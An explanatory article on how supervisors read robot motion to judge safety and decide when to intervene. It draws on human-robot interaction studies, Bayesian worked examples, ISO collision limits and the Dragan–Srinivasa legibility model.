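# Legible robot motion as evidence that human supervisors use to judge whether a robot is safe

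## What does a supervisor learn by watching a robot move?

Legible robot motion lets an observer quickly and confidently infer a robot's goal or intention. It matters to anyone who works near a robot, especially a supervisor, who watches one or more autonomous robots and can step in to stop, correct or help them. Supervisors often cannot see what a robot has detected or what it plans to do next, so they judge from its movements.

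A wheeled robot driving towards an obstacle will steer round it if it has detected it and drive straight into it if it has not. At first both cases look the same, and the supervisor has to decide whether to step in before the robot reaches the obstacle. In *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018) studied this decision using simulated vehicles that drove back and forth across a screen with ten obstacles. Each time a vehicle came up to an obstacle, it had an 80% chance of detecting and avoiding it and a 20% chance of missing it. Participants could tell whether a vehicle had detected an obstacle only from the way it moved. They could save a vehicle by removing the obstacle, which lost them half as many points as a crash. They could not clear the whole screen, because a new obstacle appeared elsewhere for each one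 they removed.

### Who supervises robots

Engineers call this way of working supervisory control. The machine has enough autonomy to run its own control loop from moment to moment, while a person gives occasional instructions, receives information back and intervenes when necessary. Under manual control, by contrast, a remote operator continuously controls every movement. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, drew this distinction. The National Research Council's *Telerobotics* (1995) places it within a continuum of human involvement, from direct control of every aspect of motion, through shared or traded control, to nearly complete autonomy.

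Many supervisors now oversee largely autonomous robots. McPherson and colleagues note that human experts act as a failsafe for robotic arms on factory assembly floors. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a warehouse where robots pack goods for shipment and need human co-workers to correct their mistakes with stock they have never handled. Other supervisors work from a distance. *Attune* (2026), which examines how robot operators direct their attention, gives the examples of people monitoring pavement delivery robots, search-and-rescue robots and robots that cross areas hazardous to people.

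*Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (Lee, 2026) reports figures from Seoul for the robots of Woowa Brothers, which runs the food delivery platform Baemin. The robots cover 99.2% of their travel distance without human intervention, and one remote operator can oversee more than 20 of them, up from two or three when the service began in February 2025. Because the percentage measures distance, it doesn't show how many deliveries need help at some point. The robots travel more than 7,000 kilometres a month, so the remaining 0.8% comes to about 56 kilometres. Operators no longer watch every robot continuously. The monitoring system assigns them a specific task when a robot needs intervention, so they presumably often start watching partway through an event and have to work out quickly what the robot was doing.

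Other supervisors correct robots that are still learning. Such a robot chooses its actions using a policy, often a trained neural network. Engineers let the policy run, record what people do when they take over, and train the policy on those recordings. *HELP* (2026) describes a set-up in which two people look after twelve robots. A floor operator watches the robots on site and presses a key when one needs a takeover, though a predictive model can also trigger the alert. A teleoperator then views that robot's camera feed in virtual reality and makes the correction. People often take over because of something they can see in the robot's movement. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people already familiar with teleoperation supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. Over roughly 2,000 runs, they tended to step in when the robot's progress stalled.

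Some of this work is hard to see from outside. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) describes delivery robots that appeared to navigate the streets unassisted while field operators quietly followed them along their routes.

A person who supervises more robots sees less of each one's motion. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), a survey of humanoid robots, cites work by Wong and Seet showing that additional robots raise a supervisor's workload and can reduce awareness of the situation, and that greater automation may encourage complacency. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) describes a trial in which people watched a service robot from nearby and could correct it with a button. The results suggest that even at close range, younger users had trouble predicting the robot's next action and finding the right moment to intervene.

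### Two errors

A supervisor can step in when the robot would have succeeded or stayed safe, which is an unnecessary intervention (a false positive), or not step in when the robot is about to fail, which is a missed intervention (a false negative).

Wang and colleagues measure both errors as rates. They had people supervise a robot arm that placed coloured shapes into holes, and they compared each decision with what the arm would have done if left alone. The missed correction rate is the share of the arm's failures that people didn't step in to prevent, and the unnecessary correction rate is the share of placements people interrupted that would otherwise have succeeded, out of all those that would have succeeded. The researchers could calculate these rates because they had fixed the arm's paths in advance. Outside the laboratory, a missed intervention is easier to notice because it can end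 in a crash. After an unnecessary one, nobody sees whether the robot would have avoided a collision on its own, so unless someone checks the robot's logs, a supervisor can go on making the same mistake for months.

Unnecessary and missed interventions also have different consequences. An unnecessary intervention takes attention that another robot may need, and sometimes it does harm. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) cites search-and-rescue trials by Robinson and colleagues in 2022, in which operators sometimes helped by redirecting robots over difficult ground but at other times made things worse or added nothing. A missed intervention may damage the robot or its load, or harm a bystander. Wang and colleagues consider missed corrections more damaging than unneeded ones when the robot learns from its supervisor. A learning algorithm may treat the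 lack of correction as approval and record the failure as correct behaviour, whereas an unneeded correction still demonstrates something that works.

### Legibility, safety and trust

Researchers distinguish legible motion, which lets an observer infer the robot's goal early, from predictable motion, which matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. When an arm reaches for one of two cups standing side by side, the predictable reach is short and efficient, but for much of its length it could end at either cup. The legible reach swings out towards the side of the target cup, so an onlooker can tell early which one the arm will take, though it looks slightly odd to someone who already knew the target. The more useful kind of motion for a supervisor therefore depends on what the supervisor already knows.

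Safety needs a similar distinction between physical risk, which combines the severity and probability of a possible harm, and perceived safety, which is how safe a person judges or feels a robot to be. A robot with excellent sensors may frighten people by passing close to them at speed, while a slow, smooth robot with a dead sensor may seem harmless. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) gives similar examples of a robot whose design limits the force of any contact but which can still be hard to anticipate, and a predictable robot that can still hit someone hard enough to injure them.

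They also warn against confusing trust with trustworthiness. Trust is a person's reliance on the robot or confidence in it. It varies with experience, context and perceived reliability, which is how likely the person thinks the robot is to succeed at its task. Trustworthiness is how far the robot deserves reliance, which can differ from one setting to another. Trust is appropriate when it matches what the robot can do, so that people rely on it where it works and step in where it fails. More trust is therefore not always an improvement. A supervisor who lets a delivery robot run along an empty pavement and stands ready at the one crossing where it makes mistakes trusts it appropriately. Supervision gets worse if the supervisor's trust grows and they start to relax at the crossing too.

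### Motion as evidence

As in the experiment, the robot fails to detect 20% of the obstacles it approaches. We assume that a robot never turns if it has not detected the obstacle, and that 90% of robots that have detected it turn before a certain point on the approach. If a supervisor sees a robot still going straight at that point, how likely is it that the robot has not detected the obstacle?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of an observation, gives the answer:

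P(missed | straight) = P(straight | missed) × P(missed) / P(straight)

In 100 approaches, the robot fails to detect the obstacle 20 times and goes straight every time. It detects the obstacle the other 80 times, but in 8 of these (10%) it has not yet turned at the chosen point. The robot is therefore going straight at that point in 28 approaches, and the probability that it has failed to detect the obstacle in one of them is 20/28, or about 71%.

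If instead only 30% of the robots that have detected the obstacle turn before that point, 56 of those 80 are still going straight, along with the 20 that have missed it. The probability that a robot still going straight has missed the obstacle then falls to 20/76, about 26%.

A supervisor who sees a robot drive straight towards an obstacle learns more if robots normally turn early than if they turn late. A robot that has missed the obstacle is certain to go straight. One that has detected it has a 10% probability of going straight if robots turn early and 70% if they turn late. The likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a movement is under one hypothesis than under its rival, is therefore 10 with early turning and about 1.4 with late turning. If the odds that the robot has missed the obstacle are 1 to 4 before the supervisor looks, multiplying by the ratio gives odds of 2.5 to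 1 in favour of a miss with early turning, and still almost 3 to 1 against with late turning. A designer can thus make a failing robot easier to spot by changing only how working robots drive, even if the failing robot's sensors and behaviour stay the same.

The gap between 71% and 26% is large enough to change what the supervisor should do. In the scoring that McPherson and colleagues used, the penalty for removing an obstacle is half the penalty for a crash. If the supervisor must decide at this point, and if we ignore the smaller effects of the scoring, they should step in whenever the probability of a miss is above one half. With early turning, they should therefore step in for every robot still going straight, which means 28 interventions per 100 approaches, 8 of them unnecessary, and no crashes. With late turning, stepping in for every robot still going straight would mean 76 interventions,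 56 of them unnecessary, and a larger total penalty than accepting the 20 crashes. Looking at that point therefore doesn't help the supervisor of late-turning robots, because the best choice is not to step in, whether or not the robot has turned. If they wait, the evidence improves as more of the robots that have detected the obstacle turn away, but there is less room left to prevent a collision.

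Real supervisors may get some inputs to this calculation wrong, including how often the robot fails to detect obstacles. If it failed to detect only 2% of them, then even with early turning, there would be about a 17% chance that a robot still going straight had failed to detect the obstacle, and most interventions at that point would be unnecessary. A supervisor whose estimate of the robot's reliability is out of date may therefore misread its movements.

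A supervisor's judgment also depends on knowing how the robots normally drive. Someone who expects early turning but supervises late-turning robots will think the probability of a miss is 71% when it is 26%. This is why McPherson and colleagues model the supervisor's own, possibly mistaken, picture of how robots move. They represent it as a safe set, the states from which a robot can still avoid every hazard. Long hours of watching are useful for the same reason, since the floor operators in *HELP* see the same policy run for extended periods and learn how it usually behaves.

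The assumption that a robot never turns after failing to detect an obstacle is also generous. Robots turn for other reasons, such as to reach a destination on the left. Some movements fit too many explanations to be of much use. Pagliarani and colleagues observe that hesitation may reflect caution, yielding, replanning or failure. If working and failing robots hesitate equally often, the likelihood ratio is 1, and seeing a robot hesitate doesn't help the supervisor tell which kind it is. A slow, smooth approach is also no evidence of detection if robots make it whether or not they have detected the obstacle, though it may well raise perceived safety and it gives the supervisor more time.

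### Three questions that motion might answer

A likelihood ratio compares specific hypotheses, so the same movement can be strong evidence on one question and useless on another. Supervisors watching a robot have at least three questions in mind.

One thing a supervisor can learn is where the robot is going. The supervisor has to distinguish between possible goals, such as one cup or another, or the left aisle or the right. Researchers usually define legible motion as motion that helps an observer do this.

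A supervisor may also want to know whether the robot has noticed a hazard. The supervisor of the wheeled robot can know that it is heading for the far side of the floor without knowing whether it will stop short of the obstacle. A motion that makes the goal clearer may make it harder to tell whether the robot has noticed the obstacle. If the robot curves left early to show that it is heading for a shelf on the left, and the obstacle is straight ahead, the curve looks just like avoidance.

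A robot that reaches clearly and confidently may still be unable to do the task. It may detect every obstacle correctly and reach for the right box, then drop the box because its grip is too weak.

The experiment by Wang and colleagues shows that the questions can have different answers. In half of the robot arm's planned failures, it set out to put the shape into a hole of the wrong colour. A person who can read the arm's goal early can catch that mistake early. In the other half, the arm aimed for a spot on the workbench a few centimetres from the correct hole. On those trials, an observer could see the arm heading towards the correct hole and wrongly conclude that it would succeed.

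## Which movements do people take as signs of danger or skill?

People also judge robots by aspects of movement that nobody designed as signals, such as how fast a robot approaches, how close it gets and whether it stops for them. Most researchers who study these cues have put people beside a robot or in its path and asked how safe, comfortable or surprised they felt. Their results may not fully apply to a supervisor who watches from a distance and so has less to fear.

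### Speed, distance and a clear view

In 2012, Lichtenthäler and colleagues studied a robot that crossed a person's path in a virtual scene. *Do you feel safe with your robot?* (Akalin, Kristoffersson and Loutfi, 2021) reports that perceived safety rose with legibility in that study. Lichtenthäler's team called behaviour legible if people could predict the robot's next action and the robot did what they expected, so the result concerns predictable motion at least as much as motion that reveals a goal early.

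*Perceived safety during human-robot interaction with an autonomous mobile robot* (Haney, Ammons and Choi, 2026), a study for the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, varied speed and path separately. It placed 56 adults who had worked in warehouses, factories or stockrooms in a virtual warehouse projected onto three walls and a floor. In each trial, a participant walked to a shelf, picked up a box and put it on a mobile robot that had driven to the same spot. The robot moved at 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 metres per second and stood 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 metres tall. In one layout the participant walked straight down the aisle, and in the other they walked round the end of a shelf. Everyone completed all 18 combinations and rated their surprise and fear after each one, from 1 (never) to 6 (very much).

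Speed made a difference only in the curved layout. At 1.5 metres per second, mean ratings were higher in the curved layout than in the straight one for both surprise (1.72 versus 1.28) and fear (1.29 versus 1.05). At the two lower speeds, the layouts did not differ reliably. The robot's height had no effect on either rating, although people in earlier studies with real robots felt less safe when a taller one approached.

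Haney and colleagues think the straight layout felt safer because people could see the robot better. The curved layout changed the participant's walk as well as their view, so the experiment can't show whether people dislike curved paths or just losing sight of a fast robot. If visibility is the reason, a supervisor with an overhead camera might not share the reaction. The fear ratings were also very close to the bottom of the scale, probably because participants knew a virtual robot could not hurt them. The differences between conditions are therefore more informative than the low level of fear.

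Participants also rated their trust in the robot from 0 to 100. In the curved layout, they trusted it most at 1.0 metre per second and found it less reliable and less consistent at both 0.5 and 1.5. The differences were small, with overall averages of 91.6 at the slowest speed and 92.9 at the middle one, but they suggest that people can take slowness as a sign that something is wrong.

In *The Effects of Robot Motion on Comfort Dynamics of Novice Users* (Howell, Kolb and colleagues, 2023), 40 students screwed nuts onto bolts while a real robot arm across the table removed blocks. None of the students had worked with physical robots at university level or beyond. After each of 12 rounds, they rated their comfort from 0 to 10 on a slider. They were clearly more comfortable when the arm mostly worked outside the area where their hands moved, and their comfort fell less often from one round to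 the next. Neither the arm's speed nor the legibility of its path had a reliable effect on comfort.

Those two null results are weak. The "fast" arm averaged about 19 centimetres per second and the slow one about 10, both much slower than the slowest warehouse robot. Each of the eight combinations of overlap, speed and path had only five students. On the legible path, the arm first lined up with the column that held its target block, and the researchers assumed that this revealed the target but did not test it.

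The students' behavior also differed from their reports. In the early rounds, they paused more often when the arm's legible motion was slow than when it was fast, even though their comfort ratings did not differ. Howell and colleagues suspect that the slow, legible motion confused the students, who stopped working to figure out what the arm was doing. Comfort ratings alone may therefore not reveal hesitation that affects when a person acts.

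Smoother movement had little effect on how safe people thought a robot was in *Differences of Human Perceptions of a Robot Moving* (Schulz, Holthaus and colleagues, 2019). In the study, 38 people helped a wheeled robot collect cups in a real house. The study compared ordinary constant acceleration with a profile borrowed from film animation, in which the robot started gently, sped up and then slowed gently to a stop. Perceived safety averaged 3.98 out of 5 with the gentle profile and 3.93 with the ordinary one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

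The comparison was imperfect because the robot's momentum softened its starts and stops even under the ordinary profile. The navigation software also sometimes registered the robot as stuck and turned it on the spot, in 17 of 76 runs with the gentle profile and 4 of 76 with the ordinary one. Many participants mentioned the turning in their questionnaires. An odd pause or rotation may affect people's impressions more than the exact shape of an acceleration curve.

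### Giving way

In *Dominance and Movement Cues of Robot Motion*, an earlier study at the Technical University of Munich, Reinhardt, Pereira and colleagues had 25 people assemble cardboard sandwiches while a robot arm reached over the same table to add imaginary seasoning. The arm's software continually checked whether the arm and the person could collide before the arm could stop. When a collision was possible, a "submissive" arm stopped and waited, while a "dominant" arm continued at its normal speed. In half of the conditions, the arm also moved backward for one second when it first detected a possible collision, much as a person does when two people reach for the same object.

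People gave the dominant arm without the backward movement an average trust rating of 2.63 on a five-point scale, and the submissive arm with that movement 3.31. No other two conditions differed reliably. The submissive arm without the backward movement also averaged 3.31, so stopping probably mattered more than backing off. The robot took about 125 seconds to finish its task when it stopped and backed off, compared with 80 seconds when it did neither, and people worked no faster.

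Predictability ratings ranged only from 3.17 to 3.25, although one might expect people to trust a robot more if they can predict it. Some comments suggest why trust and predictability did not vary together. One participant was annoyed that the arm kept moving because it could have caused a collision. Another liked the arm best when it ignored people, because its next movement was easier to estimate. A robot that reacts to people is more considerate, but to predict its movements, an observer also has to predict what the people will do.

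People who are only watching may react to dominance too. Li, Ju and Nass (2015), in *Observer Perception of Dominance and Mirroring Behavior*, found that observers trusted both parties less when a robot was dominant towards a person than when the person was dominant towards the robot. They found no such difference when both parties were people.

Perceived safety can also fall for reasons unrelated to collisions. Akalin and colleagues had 27 people play a quiz with Pepper, a humanoid robot about the height of a child. At one point the robot appeared to break down, then drove to within about 0.6 metres of the player with an alarming sound and opened and closed its hands. This did not lower perceived safety. However, players felt less safe when the robot belittled their answers, when it stood close and repeatedly demanded a reply, and when it failed to understand them and marked correct answers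 wrong.

### A personal safety index

People also differ in how close they will let a robot come. Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025), in *Integrating Perceptions*, tried to express this difference as one number per person. They simulated a medical evacuation with 61 participants, mostly students. A mobile robot drove an 11-metre route to collect the 31 who played casualties and carry them to an ambulance point, while the other 30 stood along the route as bystanders. The robot drove at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.75 metres per second, and each person rated six trials.

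The researchers calculated a safety index from the robot's distance and speed:

index = [(d − b − D_min) / (D_max − D_min)]^ρ

Here d is the distance between the robot and the person, and b is the distance the robot needs to brake at its current speed relative to the person. b changes sign if the two are moving apart. D_min is the closest acceptable distance, for example 0.46 metres, and D_max is a distance that counts as fully safe, for example 3.7 metres. The formula limits the result to between 0 and 1. The researchers chose the exponent ρ (rho) separately for each participant, so that the index matched that person's own safety ratings as closely as possible.

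Suppose the robot is standing still 2.08 metres away, halfway between the two limits. With ρ = 1, the index is 0.5. It rises to 0.82 with the average casualty's ρ of 0.29, and is 0.51 with the average bystander's ρ of 0.97. A low ρ means that a nearby robot still counts as fairly safe for that person.

Bystanders reported feeling safer than casualties, rating their general safety at 5.46 out of 7 compared with 4.23. The fitted index was also higher for bystanders, at 0.94 compared with 0.85. In places, Pandey and colleagues nevertheless take the casualties' lower ρ to mean that casualties felt safer. Casualties could have a lower ρ and still feel less safe because the robot drove right up to them, and at that distance even a middling safety rating requires a low ρ. ρ therefore measures how much closeness a person tolerates in their role, and is a poor measure of how safe they feel overall.

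The casualties' average index fell from 0.88 in the first trial of each driving mode to 0.83 in the second, and the researchers concluded that the casualties felt less safe. But the casualties' own ratings of how safe the trials felt rose from 3.58 to 4.11 out of 5. The index, which is calculated from distance and speed, evidently left out something that changed between trials, perhaps familiarity with being carried.

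People who found the robot more predictable also tended to score higher on the index, with correlations of 0.49 for bystanders and 0.54 for casualties. Because the researchers had fitted the index to the same people's safety ratings, these correlations may be partly due to some participants answering every question favourably.

### Fumbles, freezes and wrong tasks

A person can feel safe beside a robot and still doubt that it will do its job. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this doubt by having people bet money. In an online experiment, 326 participants watched videos of a robot arm whose task was to put a disposable water bottle in a bin. Before each video, they bet on either the robot or a coin toss, and they lost $2 of their $10 payment if the bet failed. They also rated their confidence in the choice from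 1 to 5. The researchers counted this rating as positive for a bet on the robot and negative for a bet on the coin, which gave a perceived reliability score between −5 and +5.

Each participant saw one of 11 opening videos, chosen at random. Five showed a failure, five showed the same failures followed by a success, and one showed an immediate success. The table gives the average change in perceived reliability from the bet before the video to the bet after it.

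| What the arm did | Video ended there | Arm then completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle with its gripper closed instead of grasping it | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Reached for the bottle and froze for 15 seconds | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Put a reusable flask in the bin | +0.19 | +1.93 |
| Put the bottle in the bin at the first attempt | n/a | +1.31 |

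The arm failed at its task in all five failure videos, but people marked it down most when the movement itself went wrong. When it fluently carried out the wrong task, they marked it down much less, and not at all in the flask video. Almost half of the participants who saw the fumble or the freeze cited the earlier failure as a reason to bet against the robot, compared with 3 of 30 who saw the stapler video and 5 of 26 who saw the flask video.

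The evidence for this pattern is weak. The researchers' preregistered test of whether the five failures differed in their effect gave p = 0.034. Correcting for the three planned tests raised this to 0.068, above their threshold of 0.05. The standard errors for the five failures were between 0.8 and 0.9, so neighbouring rows in the table may not really differ. Violette and colleagues had also started with only one wrong task, the flask, and added the stapler and the marker pen after seeing how people interpreted it.

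When asked whether the robot had put the plastic bottle in the bin, 42% of participants who saw the flask video said yes, although the bottle was still on the table. A supervisor who made the same error would miss the need to intervene. Participants mostly recognised the other kinds of failure, but 29% of all participants misjudged whether the arm had physical difficulty moving the bottle, mainly by reporting difficulty when the arm had frozen or picked up another object.

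Each of the five videos showed one attempt and one failure, so someone who counted only outcomes would react equally to all of them. The participants seem to have used the movement to guess at the cause of the failure. One who saw the stapler go into the bin wrote that the robot was capable but might not pick the right item. Forgiving a fluent failure in this way would be reasonable if weak grasps tended to recur and confusions between objects didn't. But a robot whose vision system mistakes a flask for a bottle may well make the same mistake every time it sees that flask. The experiment can't show which kind of fault predicts later failure, because a hidden operator controlled the arm and produced every failure on purpose.

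Success quickly restored confidence. When the arm failed but then completed the task in the same video, perceived reliability rose about as much as it did after a success with no earlier failure, and the researchers found no reliable difference between the six groups. All participants then watched two more successes, after which 95% bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3 out of 5. People whose opening video had ended in failure were still slightly less confident, averaging 3.88 compared with 4.58 for everyone else.

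This recovery makes sense for a bet against a coin, because the robot only has to succeed more than half the time. A supervisor deciding whether to stop watching needs a much higher standard, and one failure followed by two successes is poor evidence that a robot meets it. A robot that succeeds two times in three produces that sequence with probability 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or about 15%. For a robot that succeeds 95% of the time, the probability is 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 4.5%. The sequence therefore favours the less reliable robot, which is more than three times as likely to produce it.

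Participants could not stop the arm, which Violette and colleagues note may matter. Someone who could stop it might do so as soon as they saw the gripper close on a stapler, and would then never find out whether the robot would have gone on to pick up the bottle.

### Speed as a sign of skill

Fast, uninterrupted movement tends to look competent. *Effects of Robot Capability on User Acceptance* (Cha, Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) reports a pilot study in which people accepted a more capable robot slightly more readily than a less capable one, and mentioned its speed and lack of pauses as reasons. Some people still found the robot too slow, while one disliked its speed because it made the robot seem less deliberate and methodical.

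*Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction* (Lopez, Aycard and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 111 people worked with a robot arm that either sped up or slowed down as it avoided them and kept either a short or a long distance. They then rated the arm on four-point scales between opposite adjectives. They judged it more confident, stronger, more solid and smoother when it accelerated. On the scale from confident (low) to hesitant (high), the accelerating arm averaged about 2.2 and the decelerating arm about 2.5. Distance had no clear effect on these impressions, and neither speed nor distance changed how demanding people found the interaction.

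Here, slowing down near a person made the arm look hesitant and fragile, even though a cautious driver would do the same. A designer who wanted a robot to look skilled might therefore have it accelerate past people, whereas the warehouse and Munich results would favour a robot that moves at a moderate speed and stops when someone is in its way.

In *Perceived Robot Capability* (2015), Cha and colleagues identify two ways people misjudge a robot's skill, based on two user studies, one on speed and one on speech. They call it under-perception when people fail to notice a real improvement, and over-perception when a real improvement leads people to credit the robot with others that don't exist. They also distinguish physical capability, such as doing laundry, from social capability, such as understanding speech, and a single skill from overall capability.

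Over-perception is the more worrying of the two for supervisors. A faster motor makes an arm quicker but doesn't improve its camera. A supervisor who takes the new speed as a sign of general competence may stop checking whether the arm has picked up the right object.

### What determines injury

Engineers judge the danger of a moving robot by different criteria. The current international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, last updated in 2025. Part 1 is for robot manufacturers and Part 2 for the integrators who build robots into workplaces. The sensor manufacturer SICK explains in *More safety for humans and machines* that the new edition fully incorporates ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification for robots that share a workspace with people.

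That specification, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices*, covers two methods of protection that directly affect how a robot moves. Speed and separation monitoring keeps the robot far enough away to stop before it reaches anyone. Power and force limiting permits contact but limits its force.

The separation method relies on the protective separation distance, which is the shortest permissible distance between any hazardous moving part and any person in the shared workspace, according to the definitions reproduced by Certifico. This distance can be fixed or can vary during operation. Reinhardt and colleagues assumed, based on an ISO standard, that a person's upper body would move at no more than 1.6 metres per second. If a robot needs half a second to detect someone and stop, a person moving towards it at that speed covers 0.8 metres. The robot's own travel adds to this. With a steady deceleration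 of 2 metres per second squared, the robot needs about 6 centimetres to brake from 0.5 metres per second but about 56 centimetres from 1.5, because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

The severity of contact depends partly on whether the person can move away. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, explains that ISO 10218-2:2025 distinguishes contact that clamps a body part from contact that only pushes it, and sets limits for both force and pressure. Force limits usually matter for broad, padded surfaces, and pressure limits for sharp edges on tools or workpieces.

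The limits also depend on which part of the body the robot touches. To set its early reference values, the German accident insurance organization DGUV divided a simple body model into areas and considered impact, clamping force and surface pressure in each. According to its *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, DGUV researchers searched the literature for injury data and worked with the University of Mainz to map the force and pressure at which people begin to feel pain.

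The physics of a collision shows how these factors combine. If a moving arm strikes a body part and the two move on together, the energy that goes into the impact is:

E = ½ × v² × (m₁ × m₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

Here v is the speed at contact, m₁ is the effective mass of the arm and m₂ is that of the body part. If an arm with an effective mass of 4 kilograms hits a hand and forearm of 1 kilogram at 0.5 metres per second, the impact energy is 0.1 joules. At twice the speed it is 0.4 joules. If the hand is against a table and cannot move, all of the arm's kinetic energy goes into the impact, which gives 0.5 joules at the original speed, and the motor may keep pressing afterwards. The shape of the tool also matters, because a force of 50 newtons produces ten times as much pressure over half a square centimetre as over 5 square centimetres.

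People's reactions match these criteria in several ways. Participants in the virtual warehouse were most surprised and afraid when the robot was fast and harder to see, and a faster robot needs more room to stop and hits harder. The students beside the robot arm were less comfortable when it worked where their hands were, which is also where it could hit or trap them. In Munich, people trusted an arm that stopped when a collision was possible more than one that carried on.

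In other cases, how a movement looks doesn't match its physical risk. A frozen arm can't strike anyone who isn't already trapped, but freezing lowered perceived reliability by 2.46 points. That reaction is reasonable for someone betting on whether the bottle will reach the bin, but a supervisor would be wrong to treat freezing as a sign of danger. An accelerating arm looks more confident and smoother, but it carries more energy into any collision.

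In the experiment by Lopez and colleagues, the acceleration was less risky than it may sound, because the controller planned every movement so that the arm could stop before a predicted collision. People watching could not see this constraint. An arm without it could make the same manoeuvre and look equally confident, so looking confident is not evidence that an arm has the constraint.

Force and pressure are even harder to judge by eye. A supervisor can see roughly how fast an arm is moving and whether it could trap someone's hand, but not how hard it would press before its motors stopped. ISO's *Robotics* (2023), a specification for testing contact between robots and people, describes sensors for measuring force and pressure.

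A smooth movement that carries out the wrong plan is the most difficult case because it gives an observer so little warning. The participants who watched the arm drop a flask into a bin saw a secure grasp and a steady path, and neither showed that the robot had chosen the wrong object. With a flask, that mistake does little harm. If the arm picks up a knife instead of a spatula and carries it past a co-worker at the same gentle speed, the movement looks just as competent. But the blade concentrates the force of any contact on a tiny area, so contact pressure tests made with the spatula would no longer apply.

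## How can a robot's motion make its goal clear early?

A supervisor can stop a robot arm from picking up the wrong object if the arm's path shows early enough which object it is reaching for. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) proposed a way to measure how well a path shows the robot's goal early, and many later methods build on it or use it as a baseline. They assume the observer expects the robot to move efficiently. If the path so far is an efficient way to reach one goal but a roundabout way to reach another, the observer will think the first goal more likely.

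This assumption comes from psychology, where Gergely, Csibra and others call it the principle of rational action. Someone who sees a person pouring coffee beans into a grinder uses it to infer that the person wants coffee, and someone who already knows that the person wants coffee uses it to predict that they will grind beans. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) links legible motion to inferring a goal from an action, and predictable motion to inferring an action from a goal.

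### From a path to a probability

A cost function, C, represents the observer's idea of efficiency. It gives each path a number, such as its length, with lower numbers for more efficient paths. The observer considers inefficient paths less likely but still possible, so the model makes a path's probability fall exponentially as C rises. In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, a 2015 doctoral thesis, Dragan explains that the exponential form adds the fewest further assumptions if we know only roughly what value of C the observer expects on average.

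The predictability score of a complete path follows directly:

predictability = exp(−C(path))

The most predictable path to a goal is therefore the cheapest one.

Legibility takes more work, because the observer has seen only the path from the start S to the robot's present position Q and has to reason back to the goal. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a goal G is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability that a robot heading for G would have begun this way. An exact answer would require adding up every possible way of finishing the path, so the researchers count only the cheapest:

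P(G | path so far) = (1/Z) × [exp(−C(path so far) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))] × P(G)

Here V_G(Q) is the lowest cost of getting from Q to G, V_G(S) is the lowest cost of getting from the start to G, and P(G) is the prior. Z scales the probabilities of all the goals so that they add up to 1. The top of the fraction uses the cost of the best route to G that begins with the observed path, and the bottom uses the cost of the best route overall. The more the observed path adds to the cost of reaching a goal, the less probable that goal becomes.

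The legibility score averages this probability over the whole movement, for the robot's actual goal G*:

legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) is usually T − t, where T is the total duration, so it falls steadily to zero over the motion. A path therefore scores higher if it reveals its goal early, which suits a supervisor who needs time to act.

### An example with two goals

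Suppose a robot starts at (0, 0) and could be heading for a goal at (1, 3) or one at (−1, 3). Its actual goal is the one on the right. An observer thinks both goals are equally likely and expects the robot to take a short path, so the cost function is path length.

Both goals are 3.16 units from the start, so V_G(S) is the same for each and cancels out. The distance already travelled also cancels out because it counts equally against both goals, which leaves only the remaining distances to compare.

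Halfway along the straight path, at (0.5, 1.5), the robot is 1.58 units from the right-hand goal and 2.12 from the left-hand one. The probability of the right-hand goal is:

exp(−1.58) / [exp(−1.58) + exp(−2.12)] = 0.63

Now suppose the robot exaggerates, driving first to (1, 1.5) and then straight up to the goal. The table compares the two paths, assuming constant speed and the weight T − t.

| | Straight path | Exaggerated path |
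|---|---|---|
| Total length | 3.16 | 3.30 |
| Position | (0.5, 1.5) | (1, 1.5) |
| Distance from there to the right-hand goal | 1.58 | 1.50 |
| Distance from there to the left-hand goal | 2.12 | 2.50 |
| Probability of the right-hand goal at that position | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Legibility of the whole path | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Predictability of the whole path | 0.042 | 0.037 |

Exaggerating the path makes it 4% longer and raises the probability of the right-hand goal from 0.63 to 0.73. The likelihood ratio in favour of that goal is about 1.7 to 1 on the straight path and 2.7 to 1 on the exaggerated one. Neither ratio is overwhelming, and an observer who believed beforehand that the robot went left three times out of four would still give the right-hand goal a probability of only 0.48 after seeing the exaggerated movement.

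The probabilities also depend on the scale of the scene. Halving every distance lowers them to 0.57 and 0.62, because going to the wrong goal would then be a smaller detour. For the same reason, a short reach needs more exaggeration than a long one, as Dragan and Srinivasa note. Counting only the best way to finish is also easier to justify when the cost function is quadratic than when it is path length, so the example illustrates the method and doesn't predict what real people would say.

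### How a planner finds a legible path

The formula can score a path that someone has already drawn. Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Generating Legible Motion*, also from 2013, showed how a robot could produce one. They used a different cost, half the integral of squared speed, which also makes the straight path the cheapest and is easier to calculate with. The planner works as follows:

1. It starts with the most predictable path, stored as a list of points.
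2. For each point, it calculates which small shift would raise the legibility score fastest. Together, these shifts form the gradient.
3. It moves the path in that direction: new path = old path + (1/η) × M⁻¹ × gradient. A larger η gives a smaller step. M⁻¹ spreads each shift over the rest of the path, so that the path bends smoothly.
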